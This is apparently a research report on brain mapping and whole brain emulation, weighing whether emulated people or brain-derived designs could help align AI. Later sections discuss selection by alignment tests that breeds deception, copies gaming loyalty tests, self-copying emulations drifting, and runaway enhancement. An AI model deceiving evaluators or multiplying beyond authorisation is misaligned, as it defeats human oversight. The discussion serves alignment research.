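Even a recording of every neuron in a brain would not show which neurons drive which others. Neurons A and B may fire together because A drives B or because a third neuron drives both, and a model can fit the recording equally well either way. To find out, an experimenter has to activate A and see whether B responds. Optogenetics does this by adding light-sensitive channels to chosen neurons, so that a flash of light activates or silences them.

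A fly brain with 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs in which to test whether one neuron affects the other, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. In 2024, Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to identify those pairs and testing only them, which would cut the number of tests roughly ten-thousandfold. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them hardly affect each other directly, which often isn't true, at least in the worm.

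### Slicing, swelling and tracing

Nearly every existing connectome comes from electron microscopy, which images slices a few tens of nanometres thick and resolves details too small for visible light. The software that traces neurons through these images sometimes breaks one neuron into fragments or fuses two into one, which assigns a cell connections that belong to its neighbour. People have to proofread the result, finding and correcting these errors. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost when mouse brains are mapped with electron microscopy.

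Mapping fruit fly neurons now takes much less human work. In 2018, a team needed 11.2 person-hours per neuron to trace 120 neurons in an adult female's brain. The FlyWire project later reduced proofreading to 19 minutes per neuron and took about 33 person-years to proofread a whole brain.

Published neuron counts for the fly differ between datasets and sometimes within a single document. Zanichelli and colleagues report 130,000 neurons for FlyWire's female brain in one place and 140,000 in another. A separate map of a male's brain and nerve cord contains about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the cord. The best-known model of the fly brain uses 127,400 proofread neurons from FlyWire.

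Beyond the fly, the maps are unfinished. In autumn 2025 people were still proofreading the zebrafish larva map, and the more hopeful estimate was that they needed another one to two years. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. In the human sample, software found about 16,000 cells, and expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

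Three newer techniques could make this much cheaper. In expansion microscopy, preserved tissue is soaked in a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's molecules apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish points less than about 250 nanometres apart. If the tissue swells sixteenfold in every direction, points 16 nanometres apart end up 256 nanometres apart, so the microscope can distinguish them. A method called LICONN has used sixteenfold expansion to trace neurons densely in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, after only six and a half hours of imaging. Light microscopes are also fairly cheap, with one system built for expanded tissue costing about $175,000 to $250,000.

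Expansion can also reveal some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. Expanded tissue can carry fluorescent labels for particular proteins, such as the receptors that help determine how a synapse behaves. Researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one mouse brain sample. But they have not yet shown that large pieces of tissue swell evenly enough at high magnification, and existing staining methods are orders of magnitude too slow for a whole mouse brain.

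The non-profit E11 Bio uses protein barcodes to make tracing easier. Harmless viruses carry genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron makes some combination of them. Technicians then expand the tissue fivefold and stain it with antibodies in several rounds to find which of the 18 proteins each piece of neuron contains. The 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations are far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but the software only has to tell a neuron from others nearby. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if they are hundreds of micrometres apart.

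In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour. Barcodes would be much harder to use on a human brain, because researchers would have to deliver the viruses throughout the brain while the person was still alive.

Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, addresses the same problem with software alone. It proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and scores how plausible the resulting shapes are, so people have fewer errors to correct. Schons puts its speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. According to the 2025 report, the latest AI tracing methods have cut important error rates at least tenfold, and proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

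### What a mouse or human map would cost

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome in 2023. According to Schons, 20 electron microscopes would run for about five years at a cost of $200–300 million, proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Proofreading would thus cost $100 to $300 per neuron, similar to the total of roughly $100 per finished neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for recent zebrafish work. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars.

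Schons now thinks a mouse connectome would take about five years and $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. Wellcome's total was in the billions, but it falls to $400–600 million if proofreading becomes as cheap as imaging. The remaining reduction to $100 million would have to come mainly from cheaper imaging. At LICONN's speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 330 years on one microscope, or five years on 67. A large institute could plausibly manage that, but as of autumn 2025 nobody had densely reconstructed more than 0.2% of a mouse brain by any method.

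PATHFINDER's speed also suggests that $100 million may not be enough. At 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 6.7 million hours. If those are hours of human work at $30 each, proofreading alone would cost $200 million, so barcodes or better software would have to eliminate much of the remaining proofreading. The 2025 report says that comprehensive mouse programmes will need between $100 million and $1 billion, which puts Schons's figure at the bottom of the range.

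The next table extends these rates to a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres. Apart from Schons's $100 million, every total is simple multiplication.

| Rate | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours of proofreading per neuron (human sample) | 245 million hours | 301 billion hours |
| 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron (FlyWire) | 22 million hours | 27 billion hours |
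| 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour (PATHFINDER) | 6.7 million hours | 18 billion hours |
| $100 per finished neuron (zebrafish) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 per neuron (from Schons's mouse estimate) | $100 million | $123 billion |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 301 billion hours is about 150 million person-years. The figure of 3.5 hours per neuron is unreliable. It could be too low because the human sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick, so long axons left it and nobody had to follow them to their ends. It could also be too high because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, the work would take 9 million person-years, so a human connectome depends on software that needs almost no human correction.

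The last row is probably optimistic too. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,700 times the volume. Imaging costs grow with volume, and scaling by volume gives about $270 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging with electron microscopes would take 30,000 machines running in parallel for a decade. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at 10-nanometre resolution, about a million times the two petabytes estimated for the finished wiring map. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, but the project would still need facilities on the scale of a semiconductor plant.

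### What the fly model predicts

The fly is the best test so far of how much a wiring map can reveal about function. The 2024 model that simulated feeding, by Philip Shiu and colleagues in *Nature*, is remarkably simple. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

w = W × s × n

where n is the number of synapses between them in the connectome, and s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits. W is a scaling factor, the same for every connection, and it was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

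They then activated other sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. Some tests used calcium recordings to check whether particular neurons responded. Others checked whether silencing a neuron disrupted the behaviour, or whether switching it on with light produced it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model was right in 91% of 164 such predictions. It also made the new prediction that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e inhibits feeding. A companion study used the model to identify the circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

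These results are impressive for a model with one fitted number, W. But the 91% is a score on selected questions about feeding and grooming, which researchers already understood fairly well, not the share of a fly's brain activity or behaviour that the model reproduces. W was also set using the feeding circuit. The model leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons) and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. Like every other whole-brain fly model up to autumn 2025, it also lacks the resting activity of a real brain.

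### The embodied fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. A critical article, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, describes the fly walking around a sandpit in search of banana and pausing to groom itself, next to a moving pattern of dots that resembles a fly's brain. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X a couple of days later that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's figures of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

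Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) followed on 10 March with a more cautious account. The team, which included Shiu, had joined his brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. When the body touches food or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Those readings set the fly's speed and direction, or start it grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

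The wiring map contributes less to the video than a viewer would assume. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The team used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. A model of the fly's visual system feeds signals into the brain, but Eon Systems calls these "decorative" because they barely influence what the fly does. Shiu's original model already produced the feeding and grooming commands. The new step was to connect them to a body whose movements change what the brain senses next. This is useful engineering but a long way from uploading a fly. Eon acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the results don't prove structure alone is enough.

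Some of the criticism came from people close to Eon, including Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Hayworth said the company had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

A body that moves convincingly is poor evidence that the brain model inside it is right. Researchers at the University of Washington made this point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of a worm's connectome to the body of a fly, with trainable artificial networks between them. After enough training, the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring contains no plan for using six of them, and the trained networks must have been mostly responsible for the walking.

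Peer reviewers at *eLife* agreed with the message but thought the experiment should have been more rigorous. One wanted the researchers to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network, to show that the wiring made no difference. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a rhythm that is useful for walking. The experiment also differs from Eon's because Eon set its brain-to-body connections by hand. Eon had published no paper or code when the researchers wrote their response, so they had to guess at the details of the work they were refuting.

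The shuffling test would also suit Eon's fly. If a fly with scrambled wiring still found the banana and groomed itself, the connectome would be contributing nothing. Eon doesn't report such a test, but the visual model it borrowed has passed a similar one. Lappalainen and colleagues trained that model to detect motion and found that it reproduced known properties of the fly's visual neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its success depended strongly on the right wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. This is better evidence that connectomes matter than a video of a walking fly.

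### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The fly has a more convincing whole-brain model than the worm, even though it has over 400 times as many neurons and biologists mapped the worm in 1986. One reason is that the fly model is tested on a narrow set of behaviours. Feeding and grooming depend on fairly direct paths from sensory neurons to motor neurons, whereas worm modellers have usually tried to simulate a whole moving animal. The other reasons have to do with the worm itself.

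The first problem is a lack of electrophysiological data. Most worm neurons seem to pass on graded signals rather than fire spikes, so a modeller needs to know how each cell's voltage responds to its inputs, which the wiring map doesn't show. To measure this directly, researchers have to hold the worm still, cut it open and attach a fine glass pipette to one cell, or at most a few. They have done this for so few neurons and ion channels that OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, had to borrow values from other species. For BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that crawls in a realistic zigzag, researchers checked the simulated neurons against recordings of five real ones and assigned values to the other 131 by grouping cells with similar functions.

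The map is also less definitive than it sounds. The 1986 version combined parts of several animals. Later maps of individual worms show that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Gap junctions are often missing from existing maps because they are only about 2 nanometres wide.

Signals also travel outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict. Many fast effects depended on the release of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no synapse nearby. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. No worm simulation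 in the 2025 survey includes neuropeptides.

Modellers can try to fill these gaps by fitting the unknown values to recordings. BAAIWorm did this for its synapses, but many different sets of values can produce the same activity, so a good fit doesn't show that the values are right. Other modellers don't model the biology at all. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation.

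Glia and learning are also gaps. Worms learn to associate smells with food or danger, but nobody knows all the rules by which their synapses change.

Part of the problem is organisational. No single laboratory has all the necessary expertise, and grants tend to fund narrower questions. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure the input and output of each one. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, a small effort compared with mapping a mouse. If researchers still cannot emulate the worm, it will be hard to argue that a mouse connectome would be enough to emulate a mouse.

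### Models of mouse and human brains

Without a complete wiring map, researchers modelling the mouse brain have to choose between biological detail and accuracy. The Allen Institute built a model of a patch of visual cortex from measured cell types and connection statistics, then adjusted the connections until its firing matched recordings. Some of the model's predictions about wiring later proved correct, but it did not match recordings of larger-scale electrical currents until researchers changed its connections in a further study. Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. It predicts how real neurons will respond to new films and develops preferences for orientation and position similar to theirs. Its internal connections aren't the mouse's, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

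The Blue Brain Project's models of rat cortex illustrate the risk of simulating neurons in detail without a map of their connections. The largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons, each simulated in detail, but an algorithm placed the synapses mainly where branches of neurons happened to come close together. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living brain, but critics pointed out that many circuits with different wiring might also produce such activity.

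The same objection applies to the human-scale simulation from Fudan University. After the team tuned it to brain scans, its activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. But each scan element covers a cube of tissue 3 millimetres wide, so the comparison provides almost no information about individual neurons.

### The missing update rules

All of these models are weakest on learning. Blue Brain includes the brief strengthening and weakening of synapses, and some other models add a rule that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Modellers can program such rules easily, but they don't know which rule applies at which synapse, how neuromodulators such as dopamine alter it, or when a neuron forms or removes a connection.

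Since a detailed scan destroys the brain, researchers have to compare trained animals with untrained ones to see what learning changed. But if up to half of the connections differ between any two worms, the changes due to a single memory are hard to distinguish from this normal variation. One proposal in the 2025 report is to map 100 worms to measure how much they vary. This would be affordable for worms, but 100 mouse brains would cost $10 billion even at the price Schons hopes for.

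Recordings of living animals are too short to fill the gap. In one of the longest fly studies, researchers recorded for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, about 15 hours in total. Studies this long usually follow only a few neurons. For every species in the survey, the longest recordings are at least two to three orders of magnitude shorter than the animal's life.

Even a series of perfect wiring maps might leave out part of the learning rule. When a zebrafish larva gets used to a repeated startling stimulus, the long-term form of this learning requires its cells to make new proteins. A model of that process needs to include what triggers the protein production and which synapses the proteins affect. Expansion microscopy could help because it can show which proteins are at a synapse. But it too works only on dead tissue, so it would show the result of learning in one animal at one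 moment, and researchers would still have to infer the steps that produced it.

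## The case for emulated people as a human-aligned form of machine intelligence

Suppose neuroscientists find the missing update rules and manage to emulate a particular person faithfully. The result would be an intelligent program whose character nobody had to design. Foresight Institute describes such software as human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

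1. A faithful emulation keeps the values of the person it copies.
2. Those values are safer than the values of a designed AI (one that engineers build and train) whose alignment nobody has established.
3. Emulations with such values could do work that lowers the risk from AI.

If all three hold, emulations should make the world safer, provided they arrive before AGI and cost little enough to run. But the word "simply" depends on a further, unstated assumption that a person's values stay safe in circumstances no person has lived through, such as existing as a thousand copies.

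People were debating this before the 2023 meeting near Oxford. In March 2019 the Carboncopies foundation streamed a workshop on emulation and AI safety, which one of its board members, Wiley (2019), summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Randal Koene first asked whether emulation would help people keep pace with AI or add a new danger, for instance if one malicious person uploaded himself and became too powerful to stop. He then interviewed Anders Sandberg, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In Wiley's account, none of the three argued that emulations would be safe because they were human.

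### Two uses for an emulated person

One proposal is for an institution to choose a trusted person with a long record of honesty and skill, scan their brain, and run many copies to do AI safety research or supervise AI systems. Participants in 2023 hoped that emulations would help with "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. They also mentioned new sources of feedback for training. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and copies of one careful rater could presumably supply far more ratings than the original.

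This use requires both success level 5, at which the program is a copy of the trusted person, and level 6a, at which it can do the job. *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, equates whole brain emulation with level 6a to set aside questions about consciousness. That definition is too loose for safety purposes, since a good enough chatbot might fill the same role without inheriting anybody's values. A generic emulation at level 4 might be an excellent researcher, but it would have no past, so nobody would have particular grounds for trusting it. A frozen emulation would also be unsuitable, because it cannot learn.

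The more ambitious proposal is enhancement, in which engineers would raise an emulated person's abilities step by step until it became a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that still cared about what the original cared about. The group planning a new roadmap in 2024 thought that its "aligned by default" emulations might have superhuman capabilities. A table in Rao's report of that meeting also suggests that faithful emulations could solve alignment if one of them became a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival. Enhancement has to start from level 5 with the full capacity to learn, but the 2008 scale ends at matching the original, so it has no level that describes successful enhancement.

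Tallinn doubted that emulation was a practical way to keep up with AI, and said that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. The analogy is a serious objection to any plan that requires copies of people to outperform AI. It matters less for oversight, because an auditor can catch fraud at a company she could never run. How much this helps depends on how much easier it is to check an AI system's work than to produce it, which will vary by task. Copies skilled enough for safety research could also build dangerous AI, so the third premise depends partly on who employs them.

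### Whether a copy keeps the person's values

Values affect how a brain responds to events and what it learns from them. An emulation that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour should therefore reproduce the values too, even if nobody can write them down. According to Rao, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued in a talk at the 2024 workshop that successful emulations should have the same values as biological humans, so nobody would need to specify their initial values. This is an advantage over AI models, whose designers have to convey what they want through training data, ratings and instructions, and may leave out something important.

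How much of the advantage remains depends on how accurate the copy is. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online discussion group, points out that an AI based on only a few key insights about the brain might be very unlike a human. An imperfect emulation lies somewhere between such an AI and the original person, and nobody knows how quickly values degrade as the copy becomes less accurate.

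Small chemical changes can alter a person a lot, as psychiatric drugs and genetic differences show. For example, changing a single amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects someone's style of thinking. A scan that recorded every connection correctly but misidentified one kind of receptor could therefore produce an emulation with a different temperament. John Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least detail level 4 (spiking neurons), and capturing everything ion channels and chemical messengers contribute would probably take level 6 or finer.

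Even success at level 5 would not guarantee that an emulation kept the original person's values. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion requires the emulation to resemble the original more than it resembles anyone else, and doesn't mention values. A kind man made callous by illness still resembles his earlier self more than he resembles anyone else, so a callous copy of a kind man could also pass.

Proponents can reply that people take medication, lose sleep and grow old, and their colleagues mostly still trust them. On this view, an emulation only has to stay within the range of ordinary human variation. Engineers could also correct a full emulation that came out slightly wrong. In a table, Rao suggests using low-fidelity models to "re-align" it.

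The correction would probably work best for everyday conduct, which would make up most of the recordings behind such models. But an overseer of powerful AI may face choices unlike anything in the recordings, and Rao's table lists poor robustness outside the data among the risks of low-fidelity models. Early animal tests wouldn't help much either, because an emulated snail may show that it remembers its training, but snails have no scruples, so the test can't show whether emulation preserves them.

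If the fault lies in the update rules, the copy might pass every test in its first hour and then become a different person over the following months. The immediate tests that Linssen and Koene recommend would miss this change, so someone would have to repeat them for as long as the copy had responsibilities.

### Whether human values are safe enough

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad reject the idea that human values are a safe target for AI. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so natural selection could plausibly make any evolved mind selfish, competitive and hungry for power. The paper applies this argument to alien life,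 but an emulated human would inherit the same traits by direct copying.

Designed AI might avoid human failings. In a forum discussion of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, one commenter compares AI training to selective breeding and argues that developers can select for helpfulness and self-sacrifice well beyond the human level. A forum comment carries little authority, but emulation does have a limit here, because it can only copy a character that some human already has. Training doesn't have this limit, but it doesn't guarantee that developers have rewarded the character they wanted.

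The usual reply is that an institution could choose to emulate people with decades of good conduct, and that nobody proposes copying the average person. People also know a lot about how other people go wrong, and societies have developed audits, juries and term limits to contain the damage. A misaligned AI might fail in ways nobody has prepared for.

The argument that emulations are safer because they inherit human values depends on which AI they are compared with. An emulation of even a vain and short-tempered person seems preferable to an AI pursuing a harmful goal. But if developers learn to align AI well, the emulation's values add little and its human weaknesses become a disadvantage. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think alignment research is likely to fail.

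Somebody would also have to choose whom to copy. At the 2019 workshop, Goertzel asked whether a few wise people or the public at large should control AI. He observed that control had so far gone to the few corporate and military leaders who happened to take it, and that they had not been selected for wisdom. He favoured democratic control. Wiley was unconvinced, because crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can mistreat minorities. The same disagreement would presumably arise over whose brain to scan, but commerce might settle it first, and not necessarily in favour of people anybody would trust with power. The economist Robin Hanson told the 2023 workshop that if emulations became cheap, most would be copies of the most productive people.

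### Value drift among copies

A copy that starts with good values may not keep them, and a population of copies can change even if its members don't. Avramidou's talk was mainly about the second problem. According to Rao's summary, she used evolutionary theory to ask how values change over time among replicators, things that copy themselves. Those that leave the most copies benefit in the long run. Emulations could multiply much faster than any animal, because copying one means copying a file.

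For example, an organisation might run 1,000 copies of an admirable person, and small differences in experience might leave ten of them willing to copy themselves whenever they can. If those ten and their descendants double in number every month while the other 990 stay constant, they will number 1,280 after seven months and form the majority, even if none of the original thousand changes their mind during those months.

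Avramidou argued that drift need not make emulations unsafe, because behaviour and value drift depend on the environment, which people can shape for good outcomes. She urged researchers to study emulations' incentives to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans, and to look for arrangements that also benefit humans. In the example, a rule that only an outside body may authorise new copies would stop the ten. This is a sensible answer, but it changes the argument for safety, which would then depend on people designing good institutions for emulations and enforcing the rules, rather than simply on emulations coming from human brains.

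Hanson's forecast suggests how unhelpful the default environment could be. He expects emulations to run much faster than humans and work long hours for subsistence wages, after a transition of less than a decade. Such an economy would favour copies that work without complaint over those that stop to raise a safety concern.

Human cultures drift as well, so some change would be normal. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the norms of today's cultures drift faster than they did centuries ago, with weaker selection to correct them and less variety to select from. A community of copies of five people would begin with hardly any variety. It would also be bad at catching mistakes, because a hundred copies of one person would probably share the same blind spots, so their unanimous vote would be little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

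Speed and isolation affect each copy individually. An emulation running at ten times human speed would live through ten years between two annual reviews. Ordinary people would seem painfully slow to it, so it might spend most of its time with other copies. Even a long record of good conduct by the original person would not show how the copies would behave after ten years like that, or with authority over systems the rest of the world depends on.

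Proponents answer that supervisors could run the copies at normal speed, keep them in touch with friends, give each one limited authority, and restart them from a saved state before they have time to drift. Restarting is the most useful of these safeguards and has no equivalent for human employees. But a copy that is restarted every morning cannot build on the previous day's work, which leaves it nearly as limited as a frozen emulation. Longer sessions would allow real research but also give the copies more time to drift. Repeatedly restarting someone may also be mistreatment. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both unaligned systems and the mistreatment of systems that deserve moral consideration.

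### Enhancement into a superintelligence

Enhancing an emulation changes the brain whose values it is supposed to preserve. In 2019, Tallinn warned of an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. An engineer might, for example, make an emulation more productive by reducing how much other people's distress distracts it. The edit would look like an improvement on every measure of output, so competitors would have a reason to copy it. Tallinn thought that emulation could set off a runaway increase in capability in this way, by a different route from AGI.

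Carboncopies' *AI Safety*, the event's web page, had asked how an emulation could follow an engineered or predictable course of self-improvement at all, and complained that people who warn of a runaway emulation don't clarify the scenario. Tallinn's valley at least outlines one. Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered AI should do better.

The 2024 participants listed value drift and damage to mental health among the risks of making people more intelligent, since a brain outside the normal range may behave unpredictably. They were considering brain-computer interfaces and gene editing, but engineers could alter an emulation much more drastically. If a common antidepressant can change someone's emotional life, a large addition to the brain could plausibly change a lot more. Nobody has identified a part of the brain that engineers could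 enlarge to add intelligence without changing character.

The natural defence is to enhance the emulation slowly. Engineers would make one small change, run the tests, let unmodified copies of the same person judge the result, and undo the change if they objected. Sandberg's 2019 remarks about AI support this approach. He thought the worst case was a system that works reasonably well until it reaches a point where its dangers can no longer be avoided, so it is better to encounter the risks early, while the system is still manageable. Staged enhancement could reveal problems while the emulation was only slightly more capable than its colleagues.

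Small changes can still add up. Each version might approve of a slightly different successor, even though the first would be horrified by the fiftieth. Engineers could compare every version with the original rather than with its predecessor, which would catch crude changes such as a loss of sympathy. This works less well once the enhanced mind reaches conclusions by reasoning that the original cannot follow. The original must then judge whether a change of mind reflects insight or malfunction without understanding the reasons for it, which is the same scalable oversight problem that emulations were supposed to help solve.

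Dale and Saad suggest how such a change of mind might come about. They discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them. For instance, a person may feel that strangers matter less than relatives only because the feeling helped ancestors spread their genes, and may decide on reflection to disregard it. A much more intelligent emulation might accept many such arguments and abandon some of the values its makers had chosen it for. Whether that would be a failure depends on what people wanted from it. Jan Kirchner raised this issue at the 2024 workshop, where he distinguished the technical challenge of aligning AI to a target from the philosophical one of choosing the target.

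Enhancement is therefore much harder to defend than copying. A copied researcher has to remain recognisably the same person for the length of a job, as most people do in ordinary life. An enhanced emulation has to become far more capable without its values getting worse, and there is no human precedent for that on the necessary scale.

### Testing an emulation and testing an AI model

An emulation and a designed AI are both software, so engineers could in principle pause either one, read every stored number and run it again. Developers can also put a language model through huge numbers of staged situations and retrain it when it misbehaves, but both methods are harder to use on an emulated person. Staging a thousand fake emergencies to find out whether an emulated woman takes bribes would be hard to justify if she is conscious, and she would soon suspect that every emergency was fake. Retraining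 her would defeat the purpose, because the institution chose her for the character she already had.

Proponents can point out that people have long experience of judging one another, and that an emulation could explain itself in familiar terms. Its supervisors could also record every simulated neuron, which is impossible with a living person. But the recordings would expose a lie only if someone knew what lying looks like in that brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan does not require researchers to understand how a brain thinks, and without that understanding an emulation would be difficult to inspect.

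Tests of designed AI have their own weaknesses. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, objects that developers judge alignment mainly by scores on standard benchmarks. In his simulation, each belief a model might hold has a score on an alignment test and a true effect. He applies different methods of selection to populations of these beliefs and shows how repeated alignment testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population. Eicher did not test any leading AI model, so his result describes a way in which testing can mislead developers but does not estimate how often that happens.

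This supports the second premise to some extent, since a good test score is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears. It is also a warning to anyone who plans to employ emulations. An institution that keeps the copies who pass its loyalty tests and deletes the rest is selecting for the ability to pass them, and after enough rounds the survivors could include copies that have learned to give the answers the examiners want.

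Nobody has comparable evidence about emulations because nobody has one to test. Trust in them comes from trust in the people they would copy. Even frequent misbehavior by AI models cannot show that a copied person would do better. The nearest substitute for testing an emulated person would be a long study of an emulated mammal, to see whether its temperament lasts along with its memories. If an emulated dog were still as gentle as the original after a year, that would be modest evidence for the first premise.

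## The case for using brain maps to align designed AI

Brain maps might help with alignment even if nobody ever runs an emulation of a person. Engineers would go on designing AI, but they would borrow from the brain whatever makes most people reasonably kind and dependable. The argument has three premises:

1. Brains contain mechanisms that produce social motives and values.
2. Brain mapping can reveal how those mechanisms work.
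3. Engineers can build what they learn into designed AI.

Using brain maps to align designed AI is easier than copying a person in one respect, since maps of a few brain regions, or of animal brains, might be enough. But it is harder in another, because engineers have to know how kindness works to build it into a different sort of machine, whereas a faithful emulation would inherit a person's kindness even if nobody understood it.

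### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

The best-known version of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI. It is modelled on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and the program gradually learns to do whatever scores well. Byrnes thinks the brain has a similar division of labour.

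*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises Byrnes's account. In it, a learning system, which includes the neocortex and parts of several other regions, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during the animal's life. Byrnes roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. A much smaller steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, has circuits largely specified by genes from birth and sends the learning system rewards and other training signals.

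For example, a toddler hands another child a toy, and the other child smiles. If some innate circuit treats the smile as rewarding, the toddler's cortex will learn that sharing leads to smiles, and over the years it may learn subtler ways of pleasing people. Byrnes holds that all human motives ultimately come from "relatively simple, genetically hardcoded circuits" in the steering system. He therefore proposes finding the circuits behind social and moral intuitions, editing them where necessary, and giving AGI an equivalent. He doesn't recommend reading values directly from an adult's cortex, because decades of learning have made it too complicated.

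In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues that whether faster brain mapping makes the arrival of AGI go better or worse depends on whether scientists first understand the brain's learning system or its steering system. If they understand the learning system first, people will be able to build powerful brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it feel compassion, even if they want it to. Byrnes would prefer that they understand the steering system first, ideally long before the learning system. He complains that neuroscience is doing the opposite, because the researchers who are best at algorithms mostly study how reward signals change the learning system, while he wants to know how the brain calculates those signals.

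He favours connectomics because he expects it to help much more with steering than with learning. A wiring map of the cortex mainly records what one animal has learned, much as the numbers in a trained neural network do, and reveals little about the learning procedure. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of peculiar circuits that each do a particular job, so tracing their wiring should help a lot. Neuroscientists have examined few of these circuits closely, except those relevant to a disease, such as the hunger circuits studied because of obesity.

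Brain mapping might also speed up dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against emulation but cites Byrnes's distinction and allows that connectomics might do more good than harm, because it needn't involve reverse-engineering the brain's learning algorithm.

Byrnes labels the 2023 post as his own opinions, not a consensus. He still used the same division in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), which also distinguishes "controlled" AGI from "social-instinct" AGI. Roughly, a controlled AGI has its operators' goals, and a social-instinct AGI has drives like those that make people care about each other. Maps of the steering system matter mostly for social-instinct AGI.

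### What a map could reveal about social motives

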